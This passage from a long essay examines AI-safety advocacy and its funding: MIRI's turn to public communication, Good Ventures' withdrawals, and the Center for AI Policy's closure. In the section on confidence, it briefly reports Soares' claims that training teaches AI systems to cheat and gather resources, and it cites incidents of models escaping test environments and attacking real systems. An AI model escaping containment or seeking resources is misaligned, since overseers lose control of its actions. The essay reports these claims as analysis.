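Some forum readers were skeptical of the appeal and asked why a donor who cared about effectiveness should pick MIRI. An employee who replied on the fundraiser's page admitted that he couldn't offer outsiders much evidence, because MIRI planned to try things unlike anything it had done before. His best evidence was the book, which had also been new to MIRI and had gone well.

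### Is the message too confident?

The most common complaint about the book is that its authors are far too sure of themselves. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote it for the website of Mechanize, their AI company, and begin by noting that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They have a stake in the answer, but that doesn't make them wrong, and it is fair to ask what would count as evidence against the theory if well-behaved AI systems don't.

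Soares told Exame in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) that today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. In his view, the danger begins when they would succeed, and by then nobody can learn from the mistake. This position is coherent, but it is also what critics mean by "unfalsifiable", since the decisive test would kill the people running it. The theory does make some claims about what happens earlier. Soares expects training on hard problems to teach AI systems to cheat and gather resources, and he sees signs of this in recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked real systems. Those incidents support his view that training can produce unwanted behavior, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would kill everyone.

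Soares told Exame that readers should take the title as they would a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes off a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he said, but the sensible thing is to stop before debating the exact odds. The comparison works for people who agree that the danger exists. Many critics don't, and for them stopping would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a danger they cannot see. The comparison is also softer than the book's flat claim that everyone will die.

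In October 2026, Soares put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. This estimate can be consistent with the book's title, which is about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence. A person who was 95% sure that building it would kill everyone would reach 50% overall by thinking there was a 53% chance of someone building it within the decade. Soares does not think that anyone has to build it, and his hopes depend on no one doing so. He wants the United States and China to track advanced chips the way governments track nuclear material, and thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop everyone else.

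### From one book to daily news

With the book out, MIRI planned to spend 2026 trying many things at once. The communications team had about seven full-time employees by December 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and MIRI (2025) hoped to hire two to eight more within three months. It offered most candidates $80,000 to $160,000 a year and invited any national media figure worth paying $500,000 to get in touch. The job advertisement describes an imaginary team meeting at which one person reports on a project with a well-known YouTuber and a Netflix pitch, while another has been testing half a dozen metaphors for one confusing idea. One of the jobs was to measure which messages worked, which the team had struggled to find out since 2024.

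In mid-2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary channel. *Announcing* (2026) acknowledges that the channel might surprise longtime readers because it also covers jobs, privacy, robots and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes that people who come for those subjects will become more willing to listen to it about extinction. It still calls for a worldwide halt. In 2024 it planned to win people over by stating the worst danger plainly, but it now also tries to attract their attention by covering less severe problems.

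MIRI also moved closer to the grassroots work it had once declined. On its action page, it asks readers to contact their representatives and to pledge to join a march in Washington, which will take place only if 100,000 people pledge. It advertised a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in July. When Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option of pausing frontier AI development, MIRI urged its supporters to write to their representatives while the news was fresh. Promoting a march costs much less than organizing one, so this may not have changed the budget much, but this kind of activity is the most likely to count against a charity's small allowance for grassroots lobbying.

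MIRI's spokespeople have appeared in outlets with very different politics. In 2026 Soares talked to Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, and to The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*, and Bourgon appeared in a Fox News segment. By late that year MIRI was publishing policy memos, including one on AI agents that could keep themselves running without human help, and giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book.

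### How far MIRI speaks for the field

MIRI changed more completely than any other established AI safety group, but it was unusually free to do so. It ended 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for about two years, so it could hire a communications team without first persuading a funder. Its leaders had already lost faith in their research, and Yudkowsky was already well known. An organization that needed a new grant every year and still believed in its technical work would not have had the money to make the same change, or much reason to.

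MIRI is also small. The $3.2 million it planned to spend on outreach in 2026 is about eleven times what Open Philanthropy gave the AI Safety Communications Centre in 2023, but less than 1% of the roughly $400 million that Coefficient Giving directed to AI safety in 2025. The field's budget could therefore have stayed almost the same while MIRI moved from research to public communication.

There is better evidence that other people became more willing to say what MIRI was saying. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers asked for less than MIRI does because they believe people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it. In September, *AI #185*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI, described a "preference cascade"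 in which people were admitting in public that they thought AI might kill everyone. This fits Duleba's claim in 2024 that many people in the field held back their real views. It is weaker evidence that MIRI persuaded them to speak, since the newsletter credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, with greatly speeding up the cascade.

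## 2024 and early 2025: what the largest funder would and would not support

In June 2024, Dustin Moskovitz publicly stepped away from a community with close ties to MIRI when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some kinds of work. He still gave MIRI $10 million in 2026. Good Ventures supplied so much of the field's money that even people who had never applied to it had reason to care what it would stop funding.

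A founder turned down by a donor who supplies a twentieth of a field's money can try other donors, but if the donor supplies most of the money, she may not even start. Suppose she can set up one of two groups. The first suits the main donor and has a 60% chance of being funded. The second would do 50% more good, but only smaller donors would consider it, so its chance is 20%. If the first would do 100 units of good, its expected value is 60 units and the second's is 30. She starts the first, and the loss of the second won't appear in grant records because she never applied for money for it. Vague limits on what the main donor will fund make this worse, since a careful founder will also avoid projects that might have been within them.

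### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In *An update from Good Ventures*, posted to the EA Forum on 14 June 2024, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported that Good Ventures would withdraw from "a handful of sub-causes". These made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would also not enter new causes in the near term. One critic estimated that Good Ventures was giving away about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. If so, the cuts came to less than $30 million a year.

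Good Ventures explained that it had expanded too fast. Each new area took its leaders' time and energy, and they wanted to focus on work they felt more committed to. It wrote that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that it was very likely leaving good opportunities unfunded. Berger added that Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited attention. He also called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk.

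Neither of them published a list of the areas. Forum readers pieced together one that included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, gene editing, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Good Ventures was also withdrawing from much of the rationalist community, a movement devoted to better reasoning that grew up around the internet forum LessWrong and did a lot to start the field of AI safety. There is no evidence that Good Ventures cut funding for a public campaign about AI risk in June 2024. But the higher bar was a problem for anyone planning one, because campaigns are meant to attract attention, and some of it falls on their donors.

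Other donors replaced only part of the money. Rethink Priorities, a research group, reported that another foundation had agreed to support its work on insects through 2026, while its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz defended the decision at length in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*. His comments now appear without his name because he deleted his account, according to Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), but other commenters address him by name.

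Dustin Moskovitz thought it was too narrow to conclude, as many readers did, that he was protecting his reputation. Controversial grants also caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He felt responsible for what his grantees did but couldn't know them all, and he had disagreed with the results too often to rely on Open Philanthropy's judgment.

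Moskovitz said, for example, that people in San Francisco reviled his philanthropy for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He had not voted for Boudin. In 2019 his philanthropy had funded unrelated work by a group that supported Boudin in later years, and a public clarification had helped only slightly. Moskovitz had once suggested giving money to an independent body that would choose its own grants, so that critics could not blame him for them. His team told him this was naive, and he came to agree. Advocacy groups are especially likely to expose a funder to this kind of blame, because their job is to take sides in public.

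He was also reluctant to fund research on digital minds, partly because he worried it might give the public the wrong idea of AI safety. He wrote that such research "primes the idea" that the danger comes from machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. He later took back part of this comment, which he felt readers had misunderstood. He wrote that he had not meant to argue against the research and hoped someone else would fund it.

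Moskovitz also mentioned "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work," which is unusually direct evidence that a major donor feared the consequences of political giving. But he gave it as an example of a burden he was willing to bear because he believed in the work. The fear seems to have made him less patient with trouble from causes he cared about less.

Moskovitz's main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. Habryka had a stake in the argument because Lightcone could no longer get money from Good Ventures. He said the new policy worked more like a blacklist than a narrowing of priorities, because a group could work on AI safety, as his did, and still lose all its support over its associations. Moskovitz replied that "broad strokes" had been necessary because he could not judge every grantee separately.

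Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press concerned work that Good Ventures would continue to fund, especially work on AI risk. Moskovitz agreed that the bad press would continue, but said he came from the "less is less" school of public relations. Some people thought the withdrawal was healthy. One argued that a project does better with funders who fully believe in it than with a reluctant one. This is a good argument if the project can find such funders.

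In April 2025, Habryka went further, claiming on a podcast that a project now had to pose an *obviously* low risk to Moskovitz's reputation because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record a reply but sent a written one. A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected the idea that this was all about reputation. The correction is fair, but Habryka's point about contact doesn't depend on Moskovitz's motive. Public campaigns rarely look safe at a glance, so staff who can argue for only a few exceptions will mostly put forward other projects.

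### Conservative AI advocacy

On 14 November 2024, nine days after the US election, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, posted on the EA Forum to correct what he saw as misconceptions about the organization's grants (*lukeprog's Quick takes*, 2024). He wrote that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures, and that in the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had dropped. He called Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible AI funders he advised.

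Muehlhauser also wrote that most people in AI policy were personally left of center, so he considered work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected". His team regularly recommended right-of-center projects "to several funders". A reader named Jason pointed out the same day that Muehlhauser had not said whether Good Ventures was one of those funders. Jason did not blame donors for refusing to fund work that conflicts with their values. But he thought a donor this important should be open about such refusals, because someone who cared about the neglected work might then choose to earn money to fund it.

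Muehlhauser replied on 19 November that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said the limits were fuzzy and might shift, but were far less strict than Habryka had suggested when he claimed that Open Philanthropy would fund nothing even slightly right of center. Good Ventures did fund work that engaged with Republicans, such as fellowships run by Horizon, which places people in congressional offices. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy Good Ventures would not fund, and Muehlhauser does not seem to have replied.

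This restriction risks making AI a partisan issue, and the fear of that was one of the oldest reasons for keeping quiet. If the main donor will fund neutral or left-leaning advocates but not some conservative ones, AI safety will look more like a cause of the left. The restriction was also badly timed, since Republicans were about to control the presidency and both houses of Congress.

Muehlhauser thought it should not change what people did, because good proposals were scarcer than money. He said "millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars were available for right-of-center work on catastrophic AI risk, but his team had found only a few projects worth funding in years of looking. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could do this work, partly because of its own earlier choices. Both could be right, because the founder in the example above never applies for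 funding for the project that the main donor dislikes. A grantmaker who counts proposals will then find very few and conclude that money is plentiful.

### The argument over 95%

Habryka claimed on 14 November that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy suggested, as Muehlhauser had said, so a project that Good Ventures would not fund was unlikely to be funded at all. Habryka thought this strongly discouraged anyone considering working with the political right.

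On 19 November, Muehlhauser said the figure wasn't true, "including specifically for my team". Habryka offered to bet that Good Ventures would account for more than 90% of the 2024 total, counting only money that donors would not have given without Open Philanthropy's influence. He conceded that the share might be substantially lower in AI governance, which he knew less about. Muehlhauser declined to spend more time on the argument but linked to a counterexample. From Habryka's description, it was probably the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which Open Philanthropy had launched with other donors to fight lead poisoning. Habryka estimated that the fund brought in $20 million a year of outside money and credited Open Philanthropy with half of it. Good Ventures accounted for roughly $600 million, so it would take three such funds to reach 5%.

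A better figure came out the following spring, when Berger (2025) reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy "raised or directed" in 2024. That leaves 85% for Good Ventures, so the earlier figure of 95% was too high as a simple share. But "raised" may include money not yet spent. The lead fund had raised $104 million to spend over four years, and Habryka estimated that about $80 million of it came from outside donors. If Berger counted all $80 million in 2024, counting only one year's worth would raise Good Ventures' share to about 93%, before any adjustment for money donors would have given anyway.

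Nobody took the bet, and neither man gave a figure for AI policy, which is the figure an advocate would need. The share later fell. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors, so Good Ventures supplied about 80%. Even then, Muehlhauser wrote in a later comment that money from other donors was scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.

On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy grants, case by case, and would again support work on digital minds. He did not think this was "a huge update", because Open Philanthropy could increasingly turn to other donors. A large increase in conservative proposals after that would support Habryka's view that the limit had been discouraging founders, but there seems to be no public count of proposals.

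### "Loudly and repeatedly"

On 3 December 2024, Muehlhauser posted his opinion of public argument about AI risk, stressing that it was his own and not Open Philanthropy's. Since 2010, he had believed, based on his own reasoning, that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose nearly all their power. He was less sure when he took other people's opinions into account. He differed from Yudkowsky mainly in how confident he thought anyone could be about technology that does not exist yet. But he wrote that people who share Yudkowsky's view should argue for it "loudly and repeatedly", because a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

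He then said that public argument could achieve only a limited amount while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He thought most of the concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. His examples of this progress were the network of government AI safety institutes, a draft European code of practice for AI companies, the companies' own safety policies, controls on chip exports and some technical research.

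The export controls are his best example. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and without a prior public campaign about AI risk. But the political will came mainly from officials' worries about China's military rather than AI risk. Karnofsky had warned against encouraging this kind of competition between countries, and Habryka replied to Muehlhauser that the controls seemed to be driving an arms race.

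The safety institutes support his view less well. Britain announced the first one in November 2023, after FLI's open letter and the CAIS statement had put the subject on front pages. Specialists built the institutes, but politicians had much more reason to want one than a year earlier. The company policies required no political will, since companies wrote them for themselves and can rewrite them. Habryka thought the policies were largely ineffectual and had delayed regulation that wouldn't rely on companies to supervise themselves. The code of practice was unfinished, and experts were drafting it only because European legislators had already passed a law that called for one.

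The examples show that quiet experts are good at turning political will into institutions, but are much weaker evidence that quiet work can create that will. Funding also complicates comparing the two records. Three weeks earlier, Muehlhauser had written that most of Open Philanthropy's money in this area went to developing talent and to research rather than to advocacy for specific measures, citing uncertainty about the size of the risk and what would reduce it. If funders pay mostly for quiet work, most of the successes will come from quiet work, whichever approach is better.

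Habryka went further in his reply the same day, guessing that the efforts on Muehlhauser's list had done more harm than good overall, partly because people working in private often couldn't state their real motives. He argued that when they pushed ahead without public support, they had to tie extinction to more politically charged short-term issues, which backfired when power changed hands. He said repeatedly that he was not confident about this.

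Muehlhauser did want more public criticism of AI companies. In November 2024 he had called their precautions inadequate and said that grantees criticized them too rarely. When readers doubted that grantees did so much at all, he posted a list of examples collected by a colleague on 3 January 2025. Of its 32 links, 29 led to posts on X, nearly all by individuals. Two days later he acknowledged that two of the people on the list worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The list shows that people at grantee organizations felt free to criticize the companies in a personal capacity, but it is poor evidence for his earlier claim that several grantees regularly did so in official communications.

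Open Philanthropy's priorities barely reflected the idea that political will was the main barrier. Its technical safety team spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on better tests of what AI systems can do, according to Berger. Its governance team issued its first open call for proposals. In August 2024 the organization hired its first director of communications, Naina Bajekal, a former executive editor of TIME. Her job was to handle the organization's own communications, not to fund other groups' communications.

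### Grants that nobody announces

Fear of publicity also limits what outsiders can learn about these grants. A fund manager at the LTFF wrote on the EA Forum that the fund was trying to support more work on AI policy, but that "the EA brand makes publicising the grants we do make difficult". A policy group might not want opponents to know that money linked to effective altruism had paid for its work. The manager also said that the fund made few policy grants partly because it received few applications for them. The descriptions of some grants also did not make clear that they would count as building up the policy field.

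Open Philanthropy's public database had a different gap. Berger explained that it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, because Open Philanthropy did not want to take undue credit or have those grants confused with Good Ventures' own. If Good Ventures would not fund a conservative advocacy group and another donor did, the grant would probably not appear. A count of the public grants will therefore understate political work, and there is no good way to tell by how much.

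Some evidence suggests that the press frightened donors. In a 2025 discussion of donors' refusal to fund the Center for AI Policy, someone who worked in government relations said an "effective effort" to tie AI safety groups to their funders had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. This person cited coverage in Politico but did not know whether it had influenced any particular decision. The account is consistent with Moskovitz's earlier remark about retribution, though he did not mention the press in that remark.

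Another participant thought donors would be wrong to give in to one or two hostile articles. This person wrote that advocates had avoided saying what they meant in order to "get in the right rooms", and that when they finally wanted to speak plainly, nobody would listen because they had got into those rooms by being quiet.

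## 2025: the closure of the Center for AI Policy and the dispute over advocacy funding

In early May 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote on the EA Forum that the usual AI safety funders had refused to give it anything that year, and that without new donations he would have to lay off the whole staff. Readers gave too little to prevent the layoffs, and CAIP stopped work in June.

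The appeal was the first of seven posts, collected as *An Activist View of AI Governance*, in which Green-Lowe argued that the field spends too much on research and too little on persuading politicians. Tristan Williams, a research fellow at CAIP, later argued the same more briefly. Both tried to measure advocacy's share of the field's resources. They had an obvious interest in the result, but they explained their methods well enough for others to check the arithmetic.

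### Two years in Congress

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had never worked in politics. Much of that team left soon after CAIP hired its first professionals the following winter. It reached its full size of ten only in January 2025 and averaged about six full-time staff.

As a 501(c)(4) organization, CAIP was free to lobby, and it asked Congress for laws that would bind every American developer of advanced AI. Green-Lowe chose Congress because it rarely repeals the laws it passes. By contrast, a new president can cancel an executive order, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI, and federal law can override state law.

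CAIP's main proposal was the Responsible AI Act, a bill it drafted and first published in April 2024. The bill would require private auditors to examine the most advanced AI systems for catastrophic risks. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. People who together suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue. Wholesalers would have to report large sales of AI chips, and the government would get limited emergency powers to deal with a system that was escaping control. In April 2025, CAIP revised the bill to appeal more to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on officials.

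CAIP's bill was much milder than MIRI's call for a worldwide halt. Green-Lowe thought a moratorium would probably work better if anyone could enact and enforce one. But when CAIP mentioned a ban or a pause, congressional staff stared blankly and soon ended the meeting. When it talked about security audits, they invited it back. MIRI argues against compromise on the grounds that a law weak enough to pass will be too weak to prevent extinction, and this objection applies to CAIP's bill. Green-Lowe answered that he would rather make some progress towards a slightly helpful law than none towards the best one. He also pointed out that the bill would give the government the chip records and technical staff it would need to order a halt later.

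By May 2025, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and eight briefings, which more than 150 staffers attended. In February 2025, it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate risks from AI. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. That is hard to reconcile with CAIP's average of a little over 50 meetings a quarter, since Congress has 535 members. Either CAIP met only a few dozen people regularly, or the meetings became frequent only towards the end.

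The effect of the meetings is harder to judge. According to Green-Lowe, three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power. Outsiders can't check this because Green-Lowe followed Washington etiquette and didn't name the offices. None of the three bills passed. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for synthetic DNA sellers to check who their customers are. Williams admitted that CAIP didn't really know how much impact it had. It was building relationships that it hoped to use in a crisis, but it closed before one occurred.

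### Eight refusals

CAIP raised money easily in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that he needed about 80 hours to recruit an employee and about one hour to raise that person's pay for a year, so he hired suitable people as fast as he could find them. In 2025, CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Staff accounted for over 90% of its $1.6 million annual budget, and it had only two lobbyists to cover all of Congress, so he saw no sensible way to shrink the organization.

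SFF had supported CAIP more than once but had announced that it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4) organizations. Green-Lowe listed eight others that had turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF, MIRI, the funder Macroscopic Ventures, the funding platform Manifund, the writer Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. Someone from Manifund replied that the platform had not spoken with CAIP before, and offered to pass on at least $50,000 if donors gave that much through its site.

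Green-Lowe later published the final letters from Open Philanthropy and Longview. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy but said it did not clear an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, for which donors' money was scarce. It doubted CAIP's political skill and thought the group's lobbying record was better than it had first believed but still not strong enough. It also said that CAIP's strengths, such as developing policy ideas and educating policymakers, did not require a lobbying organization. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that it knew of more promising AI policy projects than its donors could fund.

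An LTFF fund manager worried instead that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that kills everyone, and that it would give up an honest message to gain political influence. Green-Lowe replied by citing three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about extinction. CAIP had to convince one funder that it was politically skilled enough and another that it was not too political, and efforts to convince one would probably have made the other harder to convince.

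### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe's best-known figure is that the field employs at least three researchers for every advocate. He used the websites of organizations working on AI governance in the United States, and sometimes LinkedIn, to sort their staff by job title. For example, he counted a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organization did. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He did not publish the list because some of the organizations prefer not to draw attention to their work on AI risk, but he offered to show it to people with good reason to see it.

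The ratio depends on whom Green-Lowe counted. He excluded CAIP's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs, and counting all of them as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Adding the 64 researchers he mentions at three British organizations would raise it to 4.8. Many researchers also talk to officials. Green-Lowe calculated that if each spent a tenth of their time on this and was half as effective as a professional advocate, the ratio would be roughly 180 to 65, or 2.8. Researchers outnumber advocates under all of these assumptions, though the boundary between the two jobs is partly a matter of judgment.

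The ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't show by itself that the field has too many researchers. Green-Lowe argued that support workers are worth more when there are more people to support. A surveyor can save a thousand builders a lot of time, but in a crew of two, both people should probably build. Suppose the field's influence on legislation equals *A* × *R*^*k*, where *A* is the number of advocates, *R* is the number of researchers and *k* measures how much research improves each advocate's work. The best split of a fixed staff is then *k* researchers per advocate. If doubling the research makes each advocate about 40% more effective, *k* is 0.5 and the best split is two advocates per researcher. For 3.6 researchers per advocate to be the best split, doubling the research would have to make each advocate about twelve times as effective.

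The formula clearly favors Green-Lowe's position, but it assumes that research helps only by helping advocates, when researchers also advise AI companies and government agencies directly. It also assumes that advocacy does good, which Open Philanthropy doubted when it wrote about sign uncertainty. Green-Lowe answered that the basic research was finished. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, in some cases years earlier, but nobody had drafted in detail. He thought almost any of the field's proposals would be better than no binding rules, so he saw little point in perfecting them. Someone who thinks a bad law could make things worse won't accept that reasoning.

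### A census of grantmakers

In his sixth post, Green-Lowe suggested that funders prefer research because most of their staff come from research. He looked up the people who work on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and SFF. He fully counted someone as an advocacy expert only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years, including at least one job that involved persuading others to adopt a political position.

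One person clearly qualified. Another five were close calls, and Green-Lowe counted each of them as half an expert and half a researcher. Ten people had a little political experience, usually about a year's worth, and he counted each as 15% of an expert. Fifteen had mainly research backgrounds, a group in which he included some recent graduates. He also counted three of the ten with a little political experience as half a researcher each, which added 1.5. The result is 3.8 researchers for every expert, but it changes a great deal if the close calls all go to one side:

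| How the five close calls count | Advocacy experts | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half (Green-Lowe) | 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 | 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19 | 3.8 |
| Wholly as advocates | 1 + 5 + 1.5 = 7.5 | 15 + 0 + 1.5 = 16.5 | 2.2 |
| Wholly as researchers | 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 15 + 5 + 1.5 = 21.5 | 8.6 |

Some of the close calls in Green-Lowe's census were jobs that Longview was still trying to fill, and the census left out SFF's anonymous advisers. With so few experts, one or two hires could change the ratio substantially, so the decimal in 3.8 means very little. The finding that five funders had only one unmistakable expert between them is more informative.

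It is less clear that this explains the grants. People tend to see the merits of work like their own, and SFF, which Green-Lowe considered above average in political experience, did fund CAIP. But a funder that had decided for other reasons to pay mostly for research would also hire researchers to choose the grants. Funders also consult outside political experts, although Green-Lowe had heard that many of them were newcomers to Washington. He thought a grantmaker could ignore their advice with few consequences. In April 2025, shortly after its final decision against CAIP, Open Philanthropy hired someone he considered a real expert.

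### How much money goes to advocacy

Williams estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, or lobbying. His rough estimate from published grants alone was less than 2%, but he thought the real share was almost certainly higher because funders leave some political grants out of their public lists and individual donors rarely appear in them. He was 90% confident that it was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the funding had a best guess of 2.5%. That would be about $20 million a year, based on Williams's guess that the field received about $800 million a year in total.

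This estimate is very rough. Williams thought total spending could be between $400 million and $2 billion, so his two ranges together imply between $4 million and $300 million for advocacy.

Green-Lowe's staff count allows a rough check of these figures. CAIP spent about $160,000 a year per employee, and at that rate the 55.75 advocates he counted would cost about $9 million a year. CAIP paid well below the market rate, so $20 million is plausible, but $300 million is plausible only if most of the money goes to things other than staff. Williams's 3% figure is lower than advocates' 22% share of Green-Lowe's staff count partly because Williams compared advocacy with all AI safety work, including expensive technical research, while Green-Lowe counted only people in governance.

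By September 2025, the funders' public records on 501(c)(4) organizations looked like this, according to Williams:

| Funder | Record on 501(c)(4) grants |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | One listed recommendation, a large Good Ventures grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| SFF | Several grants, including to CAIP, Encode and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund |
| FLI | Runs its own 501(c)(4) and rarely funds others, but had recently funded Encode |
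| LTFF | None found, and no sign of a change |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund (which grew out of the LTFF) | None found, and no sign of a change |
| Founders Pledge (which advises entrepreneurs on giving) | Excludes them |
| Longview | None listed, but it does not publish most of its grants |

Several of these funders have since changed their approach. Even in 2025, the evidence did not show that funders generally refused to pay for lobbying. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that works on both current harms and catastrophic risks from AI, had the largest advocacy team in the field, according to Williams. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SFF was the only funder on the list with a clear habit of supporting other people's lobbying organizations.

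### Why CAIP lost its funding

When Williams started writing about the closure, he thought funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. People who knew the funding world told him that CAIP's own failings mattered more, and he partly changed his mind. They said CAIP had hired too fast, which left people in jobs that didn't suit them and the team short of technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, and two members of the founding team left early, including co-founder Thomas Larsen in the spring of 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that CAIP could succeed in the time left before superintelligence. Green-Lowe thought funders had given Larsen's departure far too much weight.

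The ease of raising money in 2024 probably contributed to these problems. If it takes an hour to raise the money for a salary and 80 hours to find someone to hire, an inexperienced manager will feel pressure to hire whoever is available. Green-Lowe had no formal leadership experience before he took over CAIP. Donors who gave six-figure sums after one call had not checked very carefully whether he could manage such a fast-growing team.

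A more general reason for refusing to fund advocacy was the fear that it would backfire. In a comment on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe's fourth post, a reader argued that Republicans had turned against previously neutral ideas simply because the Biden administration had adopted some of the field's proposals. Another reader replied that this opposition was weak, and pointed to congressional Republicans working on AI whistleblower protection. CAIP tried to reduce the risk by building relationships with offices in both parties. Green-Lowe chose Congress mainly because it rarely undoes its laws, but that also makes a mistaken law more dangerous. Williams thought critics should propose expiry dates for particular provisions instead of treating this danger as an argument against all legislation.

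Some funders also worried that weak advocates use up attention that better ones need. Williams doubted this, and said that Representative Foster had attended other AI safety events after visiting CAIP's demonstrations. But Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is right, one half-hour meeting with CAIP could take up all of that time. The worry is weaker for staff whose job includes AI policy, because they have more time for the subject. Any staffer may also make more time for AI after a good meeting, or less after a bad one.

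Tax law made fundraising harder because many foundations and charitable accounts won't or can't give to a 501(c)(4) group. Williams estimated that this rules out about 38% of American giving. Green-Lowe thought a charity could have done about 40% of CAIP's work, which would have been worth around $640,000 a year. CAIP was trying to set one up and had a donor waiting, but the Internal Revenue Service had not yet approved it. If CAIP had started with both a charity and a 501(c)(4), the loss of 501(c)(4) money in 2025 might not have closed both.

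A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested, without much confidence, that funders who have investments in AI companies, or friends with such investments, are less willing to support groups that would slow those companies down. The reader mentioned Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor who also funded CAIP, as an exception.

Tax law, fear of backfire and grantmakers' backgrounds may explain why lobbying gets so little of the field's money. They can't by themselves explain why Open Philanthropy supported Americans for Responsible Innovation but not CAIP, because they applied to both groups. Differences in staff, record and message must explain that choice. But if funders had held advocacy groups to a lower standard, CAIP might have survived its mistakes, as research groups with similar problems presumably sometimes do.

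Another reader warned that donors should be wary of a group that every major funder has turned down, because funders often know things they can't say in public. Such refusals are stronger evidence if the funders reached their conclusions independently. If, for example, each funder would turn down a good advocacy group 60% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, eight independent refusals would multiply the odds that the group is bad by about 26. If all eight funders relied on the same few people in Washington, their refusals would be little more evidence than a single refusal, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The refusals CAIP received were probably somewhere in between. Some funders told Green-Lowe that they had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding, and an SFF adviser admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me."

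### Grading the applications

Green-Lowe's seventh post is about how funders choose which projects to support. He had spent five years helping counties in the western United States award grants for homeless services, using published scoring sheets. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the results were public. He found nothing like this in AI safety and concluded that grantmakers were relying on instinct. He also argued that they seldom learn whether they were right, because nobody can count avoided AI catastrophes the way a malaria charity counts cases.

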